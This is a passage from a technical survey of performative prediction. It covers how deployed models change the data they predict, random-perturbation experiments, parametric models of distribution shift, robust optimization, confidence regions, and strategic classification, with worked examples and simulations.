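The operator can reduce the natural noise by using today's prediction to account for part of tomorrow's. It first estimates μ(y), the average of tomorrow's predictions among cases with prediction y today, then subtracts μ(ŷₜ) from tomorrow's prediction for each case and regresses the remainder on ν. Only the variation that today's prediction can't explain still counts as noise. If today's prediction explains three quarters of the variance, the natural standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5, and 40,000 cases are enough.

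The same subtraction makes it possible to estimate effects that aren't proportional to the prediction. Replace βy with an unknown function f(y). The remainder is then

$$\hat y_{t+1} - \mu(\hat y_t) = f(\hat y_t + \nu) - \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[f(\hat y_t + \nu)\big] + \eta,$$

where the expectation averages over the noise the operator might have drawn, and η is variation unrelated to ν. Wager and colleagues write f as a weighted sum of smooth curves, plus a jump wherever they expect one, and find the weights by ordinary regression.

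This equation contains only differences in f, so it still holds if a constant is added to f. The noise can therefore be used to estimate how the effect varies between predictions, but not how large it is compared with publishing no prediction. Wager and colleagues set the average effect to zero, "rather arbitrarily" in their words. This is good enough for detecting feedback, but calculating a counterfactual target requires the missing constant.

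For the coin whose chance of heads is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.1θ², a forecaster who adds small noise to her stable forecast of 0.595 can learn that the chance rises by about 0.219 per unit of forecast there. She needs this slope for the influence term. But to estimate the chance without influence, she has to extrapolate back to a forecast of zero, and a straight line gives 0.465 when the true value is 0.5. She would do better to withhold the forecast occasionally, if she can.

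Wager and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that a search engine was using and was about to connect more closely to other predictive systems. In this pilot, they added artificial feedback to historical logs using about half a dozen rules, such as increasing an input by a random amount if it was already high and the last published prediction was above zero. They used half of about 100,000 data points to fit the classifier and the other half to simulate feedback over five periods. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on the classifier's log-odds scale.

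The rules violated the assumption that the effect depends only on the published prediction, so no function f could be exactly right. The estimated curve still followed the shape of the best available approximation, although the researchers had helped by specifying where to look for a jump. The pilot is fair evidence that the method tolerates some misspecification, but it did not measure the live system's feedback.

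### Testing whether predictions matter at all

Sometimes an operator only wants to know whether predictions affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test for yes-or-no predictions of yes-or-no outcomes, which an operator can run before training a model. The operator assigns each case a prediction by flipping a fair coin, waits for the outcomes, and uses a chi-squared test to check whether the two groups' outcome rates differ by more than chance would explain. The operator can't use a trained classifier's predictions instead of coin flips, because a classifier is meant to separate cases that already differ.

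Let α₀ and α₁ be the chances of the outcome after each prediction, and ᾱ their average. At the usual 5% significance level, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed per prediction as

$$N = 3.841 \times \frac{2\,\bar\alpha\,(1-\bar\alpha)}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}.$$

This sample size comes from setting the test statistic for an average result equal to the significance threshold, so about half of trials that size would fall below the threshold and miss the effect. Detecting it in four trials out of five takes about twice as many cases.

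| Chance of the outcome after each prediction | Cases per prediction, from the formula | Cases per prediction, for 80% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 190 | 390 |
| 75.5% and 80.3% | 570 | 1,170 |
| 50% and 52% | 4,800 | 9,800 |
| 50% and 51% | 19,200 | 39,200 |

The gap in the second row is the 4.8 points that Perdomo and colleagues estimated for the high-risk label in Wisconsin's schools. A randomized trial could have detected an effect of that size with a small fraction of one year's students, if the state had been willing to label children at random.

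For any fixed number of cases, some effects are too small to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these "regions of indistinguishability". In their simplest simulations, ten cases per prediction were enough when the two chances were far apart, but 10,000 were too few when they were nearly equal. They also simulated performative effects by altering the outcomes in six public datasets, on subjects from breast cancer to loan approval, and ran the test on a tenth of each.

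The test worked better for some kinds of effect than for others. In one set of simulations, each prediction pushed cases towards one outcome or the other. Most tumours in the breast cancer data are benign, so when both predictions pushed towards "benign", the two groups soon looked almost the same. In another set, only wrong predictions changed outcomes, and the test detected most of the effects. An older method, which looks for changes in a deployed model's true positive rate, was less reliable in these simulations because an accurate model makes few wrong predictions and so changes few outcomes.

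The real data in the study came from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer that had placed some recommended items on its pages at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl treated the position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that they detected it in only 9% of random samples of 10,000 and 52% of samples of 100,000. They used the women's section as an example of a setting without performativity, but the data don't establish that, since an effect too small to detect could have given the same result.

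The test can also miss large effects, because it compares averages. Suppose a high-risk label makes half of borrowers more careful, which lowers their default rate by five points, and pushes the other half into more expensive loans, which raises theirs by five points. Borrowers with and without the label would then default at the same rate, however many took part in the trial. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test can therefore show that predictions affect outcomes but can't rule out an effect. Testing subgroups separately would help if the operator knew which borrowers respond in which way, but each subgroup would need its own large sample.

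### A guarantee for finite samples

The standard error given by Wager and colleagues is an approximation for large numbers of independent cases. Market data are not independent, because today's price depends on yesterday's. *Algometrics* gives a bound that allows for this and holds at any sample size. It assumes that each outcome is a weighted sum of p quantities, which include the randomized action, plus noise. If w is the list of true weights and ŵ the least-squares estimate, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

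$$\lVert \hat w - w \rVert \le \frac{\sigma L}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{2p\,\log(2p/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here σ is the scale of the noise in outcomes, L limits the size of the inputs, and λ measures how much the inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. If ε is L times this bound, the forecaster can estimate the expected outcome of a new trading rule to within ε, and its squared loss once deployed to within 2Bε + ε², where B is the largest amount by which the forecast can miss the expected outcome.

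Small random actions make λ very small. If trades vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, λ can be at most 0.0025. With one other input, σ and L equal to 1, and 95% confidence, the bound requires at least 1.1 billion observations to guarantee an error below 0.05. The approximate formula gave a standard error of 0.05 with 160,000 observations. Because the bound covers the worst case, actual errors should usually be much smaller. The bound proves that random actions eventually reveal the effect, but it doesn't help much in deciding how long to run an experiment.

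### How much a platform can steer its users

People outside a company can run such experiments too. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a platform's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in its users' data:

$$P = \sup_{f}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[d(z_u,\, z_u(f))\big].$$

In this formula, n is the number of users, z_u is user u's current data, z_u(f) is what the data would be if the platform took action f, and d measures how far apart the two are. The supremum ranges over a chosen set of actions, so measuring the effect of any one of them gives a lower bound on the platform's power.

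Ranking is convenient to study. Suppose swapping the top two results lowers the share of users who click on the original top result by 20 percentage points. The platform could make that swap for everyone by slightly changing its scores, so its power over clicks is at least 20 points. Generalizing from individual users to everyone assumes that one user's results don't affect another user's clicks, which is plausible for web searches over a short period.

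Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this effect for Google without Google's help. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged the search results they were shown. Over five months, it collected about 57,000 queries. Moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When the extension also added ads or shopping boxes, on queries where Google normally shows them, the top result lost 66% of its clicks.

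The experiment is relevant to a European antitrust case, in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner apply the 66% figure to a hypothetical competing site. They assume that 80% of the site's search referrals come from Google, that 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two results, and that the average effect at those positions is 0.8 × 66%. Google could then redirect about 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or 30%, of the site's search referrals. Only the 66% comes from the experiment, so the result is more an illustration of the method than a measurement of any particular site's losses.

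Performative power also limits the influence incentive. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained in the ordinary way on past data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the performative optimum, where L limits how steeply the loss responds to changes in the data. A platform with little power therefore gains little by steering its users. Using this result to rule out an incentive requires an upper bound on P, but experiments on single actions supply only lower bounds. They can show that a platform is able to steer its users, but an untested action might steer them further.

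### What small perturbations miss

An accurate experiment can still give the wrong answer about full deployment. Suppose a navigation app sends a randomly chosen 1% of drivers down a back road instead of the highway and finds that they save five minutes. That estimate is correct when few drivers use the back road, but if the app sends everyone that way, congestion makes the trip seven minutes slower than the highway. The trial could not measure this congestion because it hardly changed the number of cars on the back road.

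Any extra traffic in such a trial also slows drivers who received no special advice, so comparing the two groups doesn't measure the delays they share. Adding independent noise to each person's prediction therefore doesn't measure the effect of changing all the predictions together, which is usually the effect an influence penalty requires.

The app could instead vary its advice by city, so that the measured effect includes congestion. But each city then counts as one case. With 40 cities, noise of 0.05 and city averages that vary by only 0.1, the standard error is about 0.32, more than six times the 0.05 from 160,000 independent cases. Drivers in the trial cities may also differ from those elsewhere.

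Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study this last problem through an app that tests a routing model in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. They prove limits on how much worse the model can do after release, based on the number of drivers in the trial and the share who changed their route. In the worst case they consider, drivers in the trial do what the model predicted, which makes it look accurate, and the wider population then does the opposite. They also apply the theory to German employment records, where a model's predictions decide which job seekers receive training. Their limit on the difference between the model's error in the sample and in the population grows as more people are assigned to training, and they conclude that changing a population makes it harder to learn about it.

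Markets also respond as a whole. In one case of the market model in *Algometrics*, full adoption gives a price impact of 1.35. In a pilot with 5% adoption, the bold forecaster's loss above unavoidable noise is about 0.005, and the cautious forecaster's is 0.54. The pilot strongly favours the bold forecaster, although the cautious one does far better at full adoption.

Short experiments miss most of a slow change in habits for a different reason: the change builds up over many weeks. Suppose one unit of extra promotion for a type of video raises a user's taste for it by 0.02 in the following week, and 95% of any change in taste lasts from each week to the next. A one-week experiment would measure an effect of 0.02. If the service kept up the extra promotion, the effect would reach 0.37 after a year and eventually 0.4, twenty times as large.

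Running the same experiment for longer doesn't solve the problem if the service draws new noise every week. A push towards the videos in one week tends to cancel a push away from them in another, so users rarely receive the sustained promotion whose effect matters. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) explicitly assumes that feedback depends only on the previous period's prediction, which rules out effects that build up over several periods. An analyst could add up the separate effects of noise from each past week, but no single week contributes more than 0.02, so each estimate would have to be very precise.

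The service could instead keep each user's perturbation fixed for a year, but it would have to wait that long for the result, and the experiment would deliberately change some users' tastes. If those tastes are a delicate state, the experiment would cause the harm that the cut was supposed to prevent.

Finally, a small perturbation shows the response only near the current output, whereas replacing a model may change some predictions by far more than any noise the operator would have been willing to add. *Algometrics* cites evidence that the price impact of a trade grows roughly with the square root of its size. A trade 100 times as large would then move the price only ten times as far, so a trader who extrapolates linearly from small experimental trades would overestimate its impact tenfold. Linear extrapolation can also underestimate an effect. For example, few drivers change their route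 to avoid an extra minute, but many might to avoid an extra twenty.

### The price of noise

Adding noise makes published predictions worse. The usual reply is that the noise can be very small, and Wager and colleagues say that the amount needed to detect feedback is generally smaller than the natural noise in the predictor. This argument is good for a search engine but much weaker for a hospital, which has fewer cases and so needs more noise to reach the same precision. The table shows the noise needed for a standard error of 0.05 when the natural standard deviation is 1.

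| Cases | Standard deviation of noise | Squared error added per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 160,000 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 16,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.000025 |

The total squared error added across all cases is 400 in every row. A larger operator spreads the same total over more cases, so each case has less error. This is an advantage if small errors do no harm, as when a slightly wrong score moves a search result down one place.

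Small errors can do a lot of harm when a decision depends on a cutoff. Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 20%, and adds noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points to each prediction. An applicant with a predicted risk of 5% is almost never affected, but one with a predicted risk of 19% is refused 42% of the time. Most of the harm falls on people near the cutoff, and if predictions matter only through the lender's decision, those people also provide most of the information about the predictions' effect.

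An operator that uses the estimate to correct its predictions can weigh the cost of noise against the benefit. Wager and colleagues compare the two for proportional feedback. Let m be the average squared prediction and s the natural standard deviation. Ignoring the feedback costs β²m in expected squared error. Estimating β and subtracting the feedback costs

$$\frac{s^2 m}{n\,\sigma_\nu^2} + \sigma_\nu^2,$$

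where the first term comes from errors in the estimate and the second from the noise itself. They leave the choice of noise level to future research, but for this formula the best choice is σ_ν² = s√(m/n), which makes the total cost 2s√(m/n). With s and m equal to 1 and 100,000 cases, the best noise has a standard deviation of about 0.056, and the correction is worth making if β is above about 0.08. Weaker feedback does less damage than the experiment needed to remove it.

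Chamandy and colleagues simulated such a correction over 52 weeks, with 100,000 predictions a week. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, errors were at first about as large as with no correction, then fell quickly but remained erratic. A standard deviation of 0.7 was about right, while 1.3 made early predictions poor and brought little benefit later. The best level was much higher than 0.056, probably because predictions in the simulation grew over the year, and so did their natural variation.

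Chamandy and colleagues' motivating example was a classifier at Google that estimates whether a search query has commercial intent, partly from the price of advertising clicks. If the advertising team fetches more advertisements for queries with high scores, more advertisers compete, click prices rise, and the scores rise again. Chamandy and colleagues propose adding the noise secretly, so that other teams never see the original scores. Teams within the same company may accept that. Patients and borrowers have a stronger claim to know that part of their score is random. If they do know, they may take the score less seriously, which would change the effect being measured.

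The ethical problem is most serious in the test proposed by Gower-Winter and Krempl, because it replaces the whole prediction with a random one. In palliative care, one of their examples, a random prediction could lead doctors to stop trying to cure a patient who would have survived. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if an effect is too subtle to detect with few interventions, and more would be too costly or unethical, it may be wrong to deploy a model at all unless some method can detect the effect without interventions.

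## Fitting a parametric model of how deployment shifts the data

Random perturbation reveals how people respond to outputs near the ones they already receive. To predict their response to a very different model, a learner has to extrapolate. One way is to assume a formula for the distribution map with a few unknown parameters and estimate them from past deployments. The formula then gives a prediction for every model, including those never deployed, but the accuracy of these predictions depends on how well the formula matches the true distribution map.

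### Location families

A location family is the simplest formula in common use:

$$z = z_0 + M\theta.$$

Here z₀ is a data point as it would be without the model's influence, θ is the list of the model's parameters, and M is a fixed matrix. Deploying the model shifts everyone's data by the same amount, Mθ, so doubling the parameters doubles the shift. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an election's final margin shifts in proportion to the forecasting model's parameters, because a forecast of a large margin may discourage people from voting. In a credit-scoring simulator that several papers use, loan applicants adjust each feature in proportion to the weight the bank gives it.

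The matrix M contains the whole performative effect, and Miller and colleagues estimate it in two stages. In the first, the operator deploys n models with random parameters, records one data point from each, and regresses the data on the parameters by least squares. The random parameters are unrelated to z₀, so the regression recovers M for the same reason that Wager and colleagues' noise reveals feedback. The operator then deploys a model whose parameters are all zero and collects n more data points. According to the formula this model causes no shift, so these are samples of z₀. In the second stage, the operator deploys nothing and looks for the θ that minimizes

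$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell\big(z_j + \hat M\theta;\, \theta\big),$$

where M̂ is the estimate of M. Each term is the loss that model θ would have on an undisturbed case after the estimated shift.

If the data and the model both have about d dimensions, this procedure needs a number of samples proportional to d/Δ to get within Δ of the lowest performative risk. General-purpose methods that only compare the losses of deployed models need about d²/Δ². Ignoring constants, with d = 10 and Δ = 0.01, this procedure needs 1,000 samples and the general-purpose methods need 1,000,000. This procedure needs fewer because, under the assumed formula, every deployment helps to estimate the same matrix.

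In the credit-scoring simulator, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while a derivative-free method was still improving after a million. In a simulated regression with very strong performative effects, ordinary retraining made no progress, while the two-stage method did about as well as it had with weak effects. But the data in both simulations followed a location family, so the results show how much a correct formula helps, not whether real applicants follow one.

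The method also asks a lot of the operator. A bank can't lend money under thousands of random scoring rules, and if it deploys only a few rules, the data don't determine M. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, describe exactly what is missing. Suppose the bank has deployed models θ₀ to θ_K and the average data under each were μ₀ to μ_K. All it knows about M is that

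$$M(\theta_k - \theta_0) = \mu_k - \mu_0 \quad \text{for each } k.$$

A model with nine weights therefore needs at least ten suitably different deployments. If the bank has only ever changed two of the weights, any effect of the other seven fits its records equally well. The usual least-squares solution sets those seven effects to zero, although nothing in the data supports that.

Deploying the zero model, whose parameters are all zero, provides data free of the model's influence only if the zero model itself has no influence. Small perturbations could not provide such data at all. In Kehrenberg and colleagues' example, customers rearrange their finances because they know that the bank uses a model. They would do the same under the zero model, so the data would still be influenced.

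### Estimating the influence term directly

A location family fixes how the shift depends on θ but leaves the shape of the base distribution open. Performative gradient descent, the algorithm that Izzo and colleagues built by splitting the gradient into an ordinary part and an influence term, does the reverse. The learner must know the form of the data's density, p(z; f(θ)), except for some quantity f(θ), such as a mean, that moves with the model. It needs to assume little about how f moves beyond smoothness. The influence term is then

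$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\,\Big(\frac{df}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \partial_f \log p\big(z; f(\theta)\big)\right].$$

If the data are normal with mean f(θ) and a fixed covariance Σ, the last factor is Σ⁻¹(z − f(θ)). The average then measures how much higher losses are on one side of the mean than on the other, multiplied by how fast the mean moves as θ changes.

Only df/dθ requires more than one deployment. The algorithm starts with some ordinary retraining steps, estimates f after each one (for a mean, by averaging the data), and compares the changes in f with the changes in θ. With many parameters, this comparison becomes a regression over recent deployments, which requires at least as many deployments as there are parameters. Izzo and colleagues consider this practical because many systems update every few days. But a model with 1,000 weights that updates every three days would take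 more than eight years to produce enough deployments.

The step size also matters. Suppose that each estimate of f is wrong by at most δ. The error in the estimated slope is then at most

$$\frac{2\delta}{g\,\eta} + \frac{C\,G\,\eta}{2},$$

where η is the learning rate, g and G are the smallest and largest gradients the algorithm follows, and C limits how sharply f curves. Short steps magnify the noise in f, and long steps miss its curvature. As a result, the algorithm's guarantee stops short of the optimum. The gradient that may remain is proportional to δ^(1/5), so halving it takes estimates 32 times as accurate, or roughly 1,000 times as much data from each deployment.

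In one simulation, a seller sets prices for five goods, and demand for each falls as its price rises. Full retraining treats demand as fixed and keeps every price at the permitted maximum of 5. Performative gradient descent finds the prices that maximize revenue. Few people would want to remove the influence term here, because a seller should consider how prices affect demand.

The original algorithm assumes that people adapt to a new model immediately. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) extends it to populations that take time to adapt, where the data depend on both the current model and the population's previous state. The paper proves that the extended algorithm converges. Both versions estimate only the slope of the effect, not its level, so they can't supply a counterfactual target.

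### The plug-in protocol

Lin and Zrnic extend the two-stage idea to any formula and ask what happens if the formula is wrong. Their protocol has three steps.

1. Deploy n models θ₁ to θₙ, drawn at random from a spread-out distribution, and record a data point from each.
2. Choose a family of distribution maps D_β and find the β̂ that fits the record best.
3. Find the model with the lowest performative risk on the fitted map. This step needs computation but no new data.

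The parametric family reflects the learner's beliefs about how deployment shifts the data. To model a self-fulfilling prophecy, for example, the learner could assume that a share β of cases turn out exactly as predicted while the rest follow historical records. Fitting the model then only requires estimating β.

Let β* be the value that β̂ approaches as the data accumulate. If the family contains the true map, fitting eventually finds it. If not, β* is the best compromise over the models that the learner happened to deploy. Write PR^β(θ) for the performative risk of θ according to the map D_β. Two errors separate the fitted risk from the true one:

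$$\text{MisspecErr} = \sup_\theta \big|PR^{\beta^*}(\theta) - PR(\theta)\big|, \qquad \text{StatErr} = \sup_\theta \big|PR^{\beta^*}(\theta) - PR^{\hat\beta}(\theta)\big|.$$

If e is their sum, the fitted risk of every model is within e of its true risk. The plug-in optimum θ̂ has the lowest fitted risk, so its fitted risk is no higher than that of the true optimum θ_PO. Therefore

$$PR(\hat\theta) \;\le\; PR^{\hat\beta}(\hat\theta) + e \;\le\; PR^{\hat\beta}(\theta_{PO}) + e \;\le\; PR(\theta_{PO}) + 2e.$$

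The factor of two appears because the fitted map can overestimate the chosen model's performance by e and underestimate the true optimum's by e.

Only the statistical error shrinks as data accumulate. The noise in individual observations averages out, so β̂ approaches β* at a rate of about 1/√n, as an ordinary regression coefficient does. The risk converges at the same rate if a small change in β changes the predicted data only slightly. Collecting 100 times as much data cuts the statistical error about tenfold but doesn't change the misspecification error, which is the difference between β* and the truth. Methods that use no formula avoid misspecification, but they usually converge much more slowly.

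### Fitting a straight line to the coin

Consider again the coin whose chance of heads is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.1θ². Lin and Zrnic suppose that the forecaster knows her forecast biases the coin but doesn't know how, and assumes a chance of 0.5 + βθ. She publishes forecasts drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and fits β by least squares. With unlimited flips, her estimate approaches

$$\beta^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\theta\,(0.1\,\theta + 0.1\,\theta^2)\big]}{\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]} = 0.1 + 0.1 \times \frac{1/4}{1/3} = 0.175.$$

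On the fitted map, the best forecast is (1 − β)/(2 − 4β), which is 0.635. The true optimum is 0.634, and the difference in expected loss is about 0.0000002.

This accuracy is partly luck, because two errors in the fitted line almost cancel. Near the optimum, the line overstates the chance of heads by about 0.7 percentage points, which raises the plug-in forecast. It also understates the slope, at 0.175 instead of 0.227, which lowers it. The errors cancel less well if she explores a narrower range of forecasts.

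| Forecasts explored | Limit of the fitted β | Plug-in optimum | Expected loss above the true optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.175 | 0.635 | 0.0000002 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.1375 | 0.595 | 0.0008 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.1075 | 0.568 | 0.0023 |

Even the last row is much better than publishing 0.5, which has a performative risk 0.0098 above the optimum. So a crude formula can be good enough to find a low performative risk. A cut uses the estimated effect itself, which is a harder test of the formula.

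The general bound on excess loss is far higher than these results. With the full range of forecasts, the fitted and true risks differ most at a forecast of 1, by 0.025. The bound therefore allows an excess loss of 0.05, about five times what the forecaster would lose by publishing 0.5 and fitting nothing. It guarantees that a nearly correct formula will cause only a small excess loss, but she can't use it to judge whether this fit was worthwhile.

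For any realistic number of flips, sampling error matters more than the wrong formula. With 10,000 flips, sampling error typically moves the plug-in optimum by about 0.01, 15 times as much as the misfit. She would need more than two million flips for the two effects to be equal. She could also discover the misfit by testing an extreme forecast. At a forecast of 1, her line predicts heads 67.5% of the time and the coin gives 70%, a gap that reaches two standard errors after about 1,300 flips. An operator who can't deploy extreme models has to trust the formula in the region where it is most likely to fail.

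### Leaving out part of the effect

A formula can also omit one of the deployed model's effects on the data. In another of Lin and Zrnic's examples, the data follow a location family, but the learner wrongly assumes that one parameter has no effect. A bank might believe that applicants can change how many credit cards they hold but not the income they report. If the bank varied its weights independently and around zero while exploring, it still estimates the other effects correctly. Its map is then wrong by at most B‖m‖, where m is the missing column of M and B is the largest size the omitted weight can take. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, the omission adds at most 2LB‖m‖ to the risk.

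Operators rarely vary their models' weights independently. If the bank always raised the weights on income and credit cards together, a regression that omitted the effect of the income weight would attribute both effects to the credit card weight, biasing its estimate.

Lin and Zrnic also tested the protocol in simulations that let them control how wrong the formula was. The true data followed a location family plus a term in the squares of the parameters, and the learner fitted only the linear part. The models had 5 or 10 parameters, and the aim was to match the data each model produced when deployed. They compared the plug-in method with performative gradient descent, a derivative-free method, and repeated retraining.

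The plug-in method's excess risk fell rapidly towards zero without the squared term, but with it levelled off, after a quick fall, at a value that reflected the size of the misfit. Retraining soon settled on a poor model, and the other two methods improved slowly. A second simulation, in which people altered their features to get a higher score, gave similar results. The plug-in method is therefore attractive when data are scarce, but a slower method that keeps improving could eventually overtake it.

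Lin and Zrnic acknowledge that their approach may be of limited use to a learner who knows very little about how the data respond. That learner could fit a more flexible family, such as a neural network, which reduces misspecification but needs more data. They also warn that a coarse formula may describe some demographic groups badly. A formula fitted to the whole population could get the average response right but a minority's wrong.

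### Optimizing against a range of maps

Xue and Sun accept that the fitted map will be wrong and look for a model that performs tolerably on every map close to it. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution departs from another. For each θ, the true distribution may lie anywhere within a radius ρ of the fitted one. The robust risk of θ is the highest expected loss that any of these distributions produces, and it equals

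$$\inf_{\mu > 0}\Big\{\mu \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\ell(z;\theta)/\mu}\big] + \mu\rho\Big\},$$

where the expectation uses the fitted map. The exponential gives extra weight to cases with high losses. A learner can therefore minimize the robust risk by alternating between two steps: running an existing method of performative optimization on the reweighted loss, and adjusting μ. If the true map lies within the radius, the true risk can't exceed the robust risk.

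For the coin, a radius of about 0.0015 around the fitted line is just enough to include the truth. The robust forecast is then about 0.594 instead of 0.635, and its expected loss is 0.2410 instead of 0.2402. With any radius above about 0.016, the robust forecast is exactly 0.5, because its loss is then 0.25 whichever way the coin lands. Robustness favours outputs whose loss depends little on what happens. Here that happens to move the forecast towards the chance the coin would have without influence, but robustness does not penalise influence, and a robust learner still gains from any influence it can rely on.

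Xue and Sun tested the method on real credit records with simulated responses. In one experiment, the fitted map assumed a response strength of 0.5 when the true strength could be anywhere from 0 to 1. In another, the learner had deployed only three models and so knew the effects of only two of the nine weights. The plug-in model did better when its map was right, but the robust models could have a lower worst-case risk when the map might be badly wrong.

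Someone still has to choose the radius. Xue and Sun suggest either listing the maps the learner should be safe against or tuning the radius on a small sample from the deployment environment. Listing the maps requires judging how strong the effect could be, much as a fund in *Algometrics* has to justify a limit on its price impact before trusting a backtest.

### Confidence regions under performativity

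Standard confidence intervals for a fitted model can be too narrow, because each retrained model contains sampling error and, once deployed, passes some of it on to the next round's data. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, worked out how this error builds up under repeated retraining. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in a paper with the same title, extended the results to gradient steps and to AI systems that help select their own training data.

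Let G(θ) be the model that retraining would produce from unlimited data collected under θ. With one parameter and n observations per round, the variance of the retrained model is approximately V/n, where V follows

$$V_{t+1} = G'(\theta_t)^2\, V_t + \Sigma_t.$$

Σ_t is the ordinary sampling variance from the current round, and the other term is the variance carried over from earlier rounds. If G′ settles at 0.57, the total variance levels off at 1/(1 − 0.57²), or about 1.5, times the sampling variance. For the coin, G′ is only 0.219 at the stable point, and the total is 5% above the sampling variance.

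Because G′ depends on how the data respond to the deployed model, calculating a correct margin of error requires estimating the performative effect. Gao and colleagues estimate it by changing each parameter slightly in turn, collecting extra data, and fitting a model of how the log-probability of the data changes with θ. They don't have to model the whole distribution map, but their proof that the estimate converges assumes the fitted family contains the true response.

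They tested the method on a simulated loan market, in which high interest rates drive away safer borrowers, and on a language-model system. In the second, a classifier called a router chooses whether a small language model with fixed weights, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers in a fast or a slow mode. For each maths problem or common-sense question, the router chooses a mode five separate times, and the system scores each answer for correctness, with a small penalty for length. The mode that produced the best answer becomes a training label for the next router. A router that seldom chooses the slow mode will therefore produce few labels that favour it.

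The table shows how often each nominal 95% region contained the stable point in 10,000 simulated runs.

| How the region was calculated | Loan market with strong feedback | Language-model routing |
|---|---|---|
| After one round of training | 4.4% | 84.9% |
| After repeated retraining, ignoring inherited error | 92.1% | 98.6% |
| After repeated retraining, including inherited error | 96.6% | 98.6% |

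Inherited error mattered in the loan market, where G′ was about 0.57, but hardly at all in the routing experiment, where the corresponding figure was about 0.07. At the stable point, the router scored 0.500 on average, compared with 0.483 for choosing modes at random, and nearly all the gain came from maths problems. Routing is a favourable case for the method, because Gao and colleagues knew the router's probabilities and could calculate how changing them would affect the choice of modes. The questions also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't cover users who write different prompts for different models.

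These regions cover the model that a given number of retraining rounds would produce with unlimited data. They also cover the stable point if they are enlarged to allow for the remaining distance between that model and the stable point. Calculating the enlargement requires an upper bound on how strongly the data respond to any model. Gao and colleagues note that their estimates describe only the response near the deployed models, so this bound has to come from elsewhere. The regions don't cover the performative optimum or the data that would have arisen without the model.

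In *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) provide confidence regions for the plug-in optimum, including when several operators, such as competing banks, affect one another's data. They also reduce the sampling error in β̂ by using the fact that the learner chose the distribution of deployed models. But their regions target the optimum of the best-fitting map, which in general equals the true optimum only if the formula is right, though they argue that the method tolerates mild misspecification.

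How mild it has to be depends on the amount of data. If the coin forecaster explores forecasts between 0 and 0.5 and collects 100,000 flips, her 95% interval for the optimum would run from about 0.585 to 0.605, which excludes the true value of 0.634. Collecting more flips would narrow the interval around the same wrong value.

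## Deriving the effect from a model of how people respond

A location family describes how far the data shift but not why people would shift them. A learner can instead assume what people want and what it takes to get it, work out how they would respond to a given model, and add up their responses to get the distribution map. Economists call such assumptions microfoundations. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, trace them to the 1970s, when Robert Lucas's critique of macroeconomics led economists to hope that they could anticipate a policy's effects by basing it on individual behaviour. In machine learning, such assumptions are most common in strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features to get a better decision.

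### Best response

The standard assumption is that people know the model exactly and choose their best response, which maximizes the gain from the decision minus the cost of changing their features. For a person with original features x₀, this is

$$x(\theta) = \arg\max_{x}\,\big[u_\theta(x) - c(x_0, x)\big],$$

where u is the gain and c the cost. Suppose a bank gives each applicant the score θᵀx, and applicants want the highest score they can get. Lin and Zrnic use the cost ‖x − x₀‖²/(2β), which makes small changes cheap and large ones increasingly expensive. At the best response, one more unit of change costs as much as it gains, so θ = (x − x₀)/β, and therefore

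$$x = x_0 + \beta\theta.$$

This is a location family in which a single number, β, replaces the matrix M. If β is 2 and the bank weights savings at 0.6 and income at 0.2, every applicant raises savings by 1.2 units and income by 0.4. Every score then rises by β‖θ‖² = 0.8, so the applicants' ranking stays the same.

To estimate β, the bank compares the features it now observes with the average x̄₀ from before deployment. If θᵢ was the model in use when applicant i applied, least squares gives

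$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_i \theta_i^{\top}(x_i - \bar x_0)}{\sum_i \lVert\theta_i\rVert^2}.$$

One deployed model is enough, whereas an unrestricted location family with nine weights needed ten. But the estimate is only as accurate as x̄₀. If savings would have risen by 0.1 anyway, the bank in this example would estimate β as 2.15.

Yes-or-no decisions produce a different response. Suppose the bank accepts anyone with θᵀx ≥ T, where θ has length 1. An applicant gains nothing by stopping short of the cutoff or by going beyond it. Anyone who can reach it for less than acceptance is worth therefore moves exactly to the cutoff, and everyone else stays put. If the cost depends only on distance, each applicant has the same movement budget b:

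$$x = \begin{cases} x_0 + (T - \theta^{\top}x_0)\,\theta & \text{if } T - b \le \theta^{\top}x_0 < T,\\ x_0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

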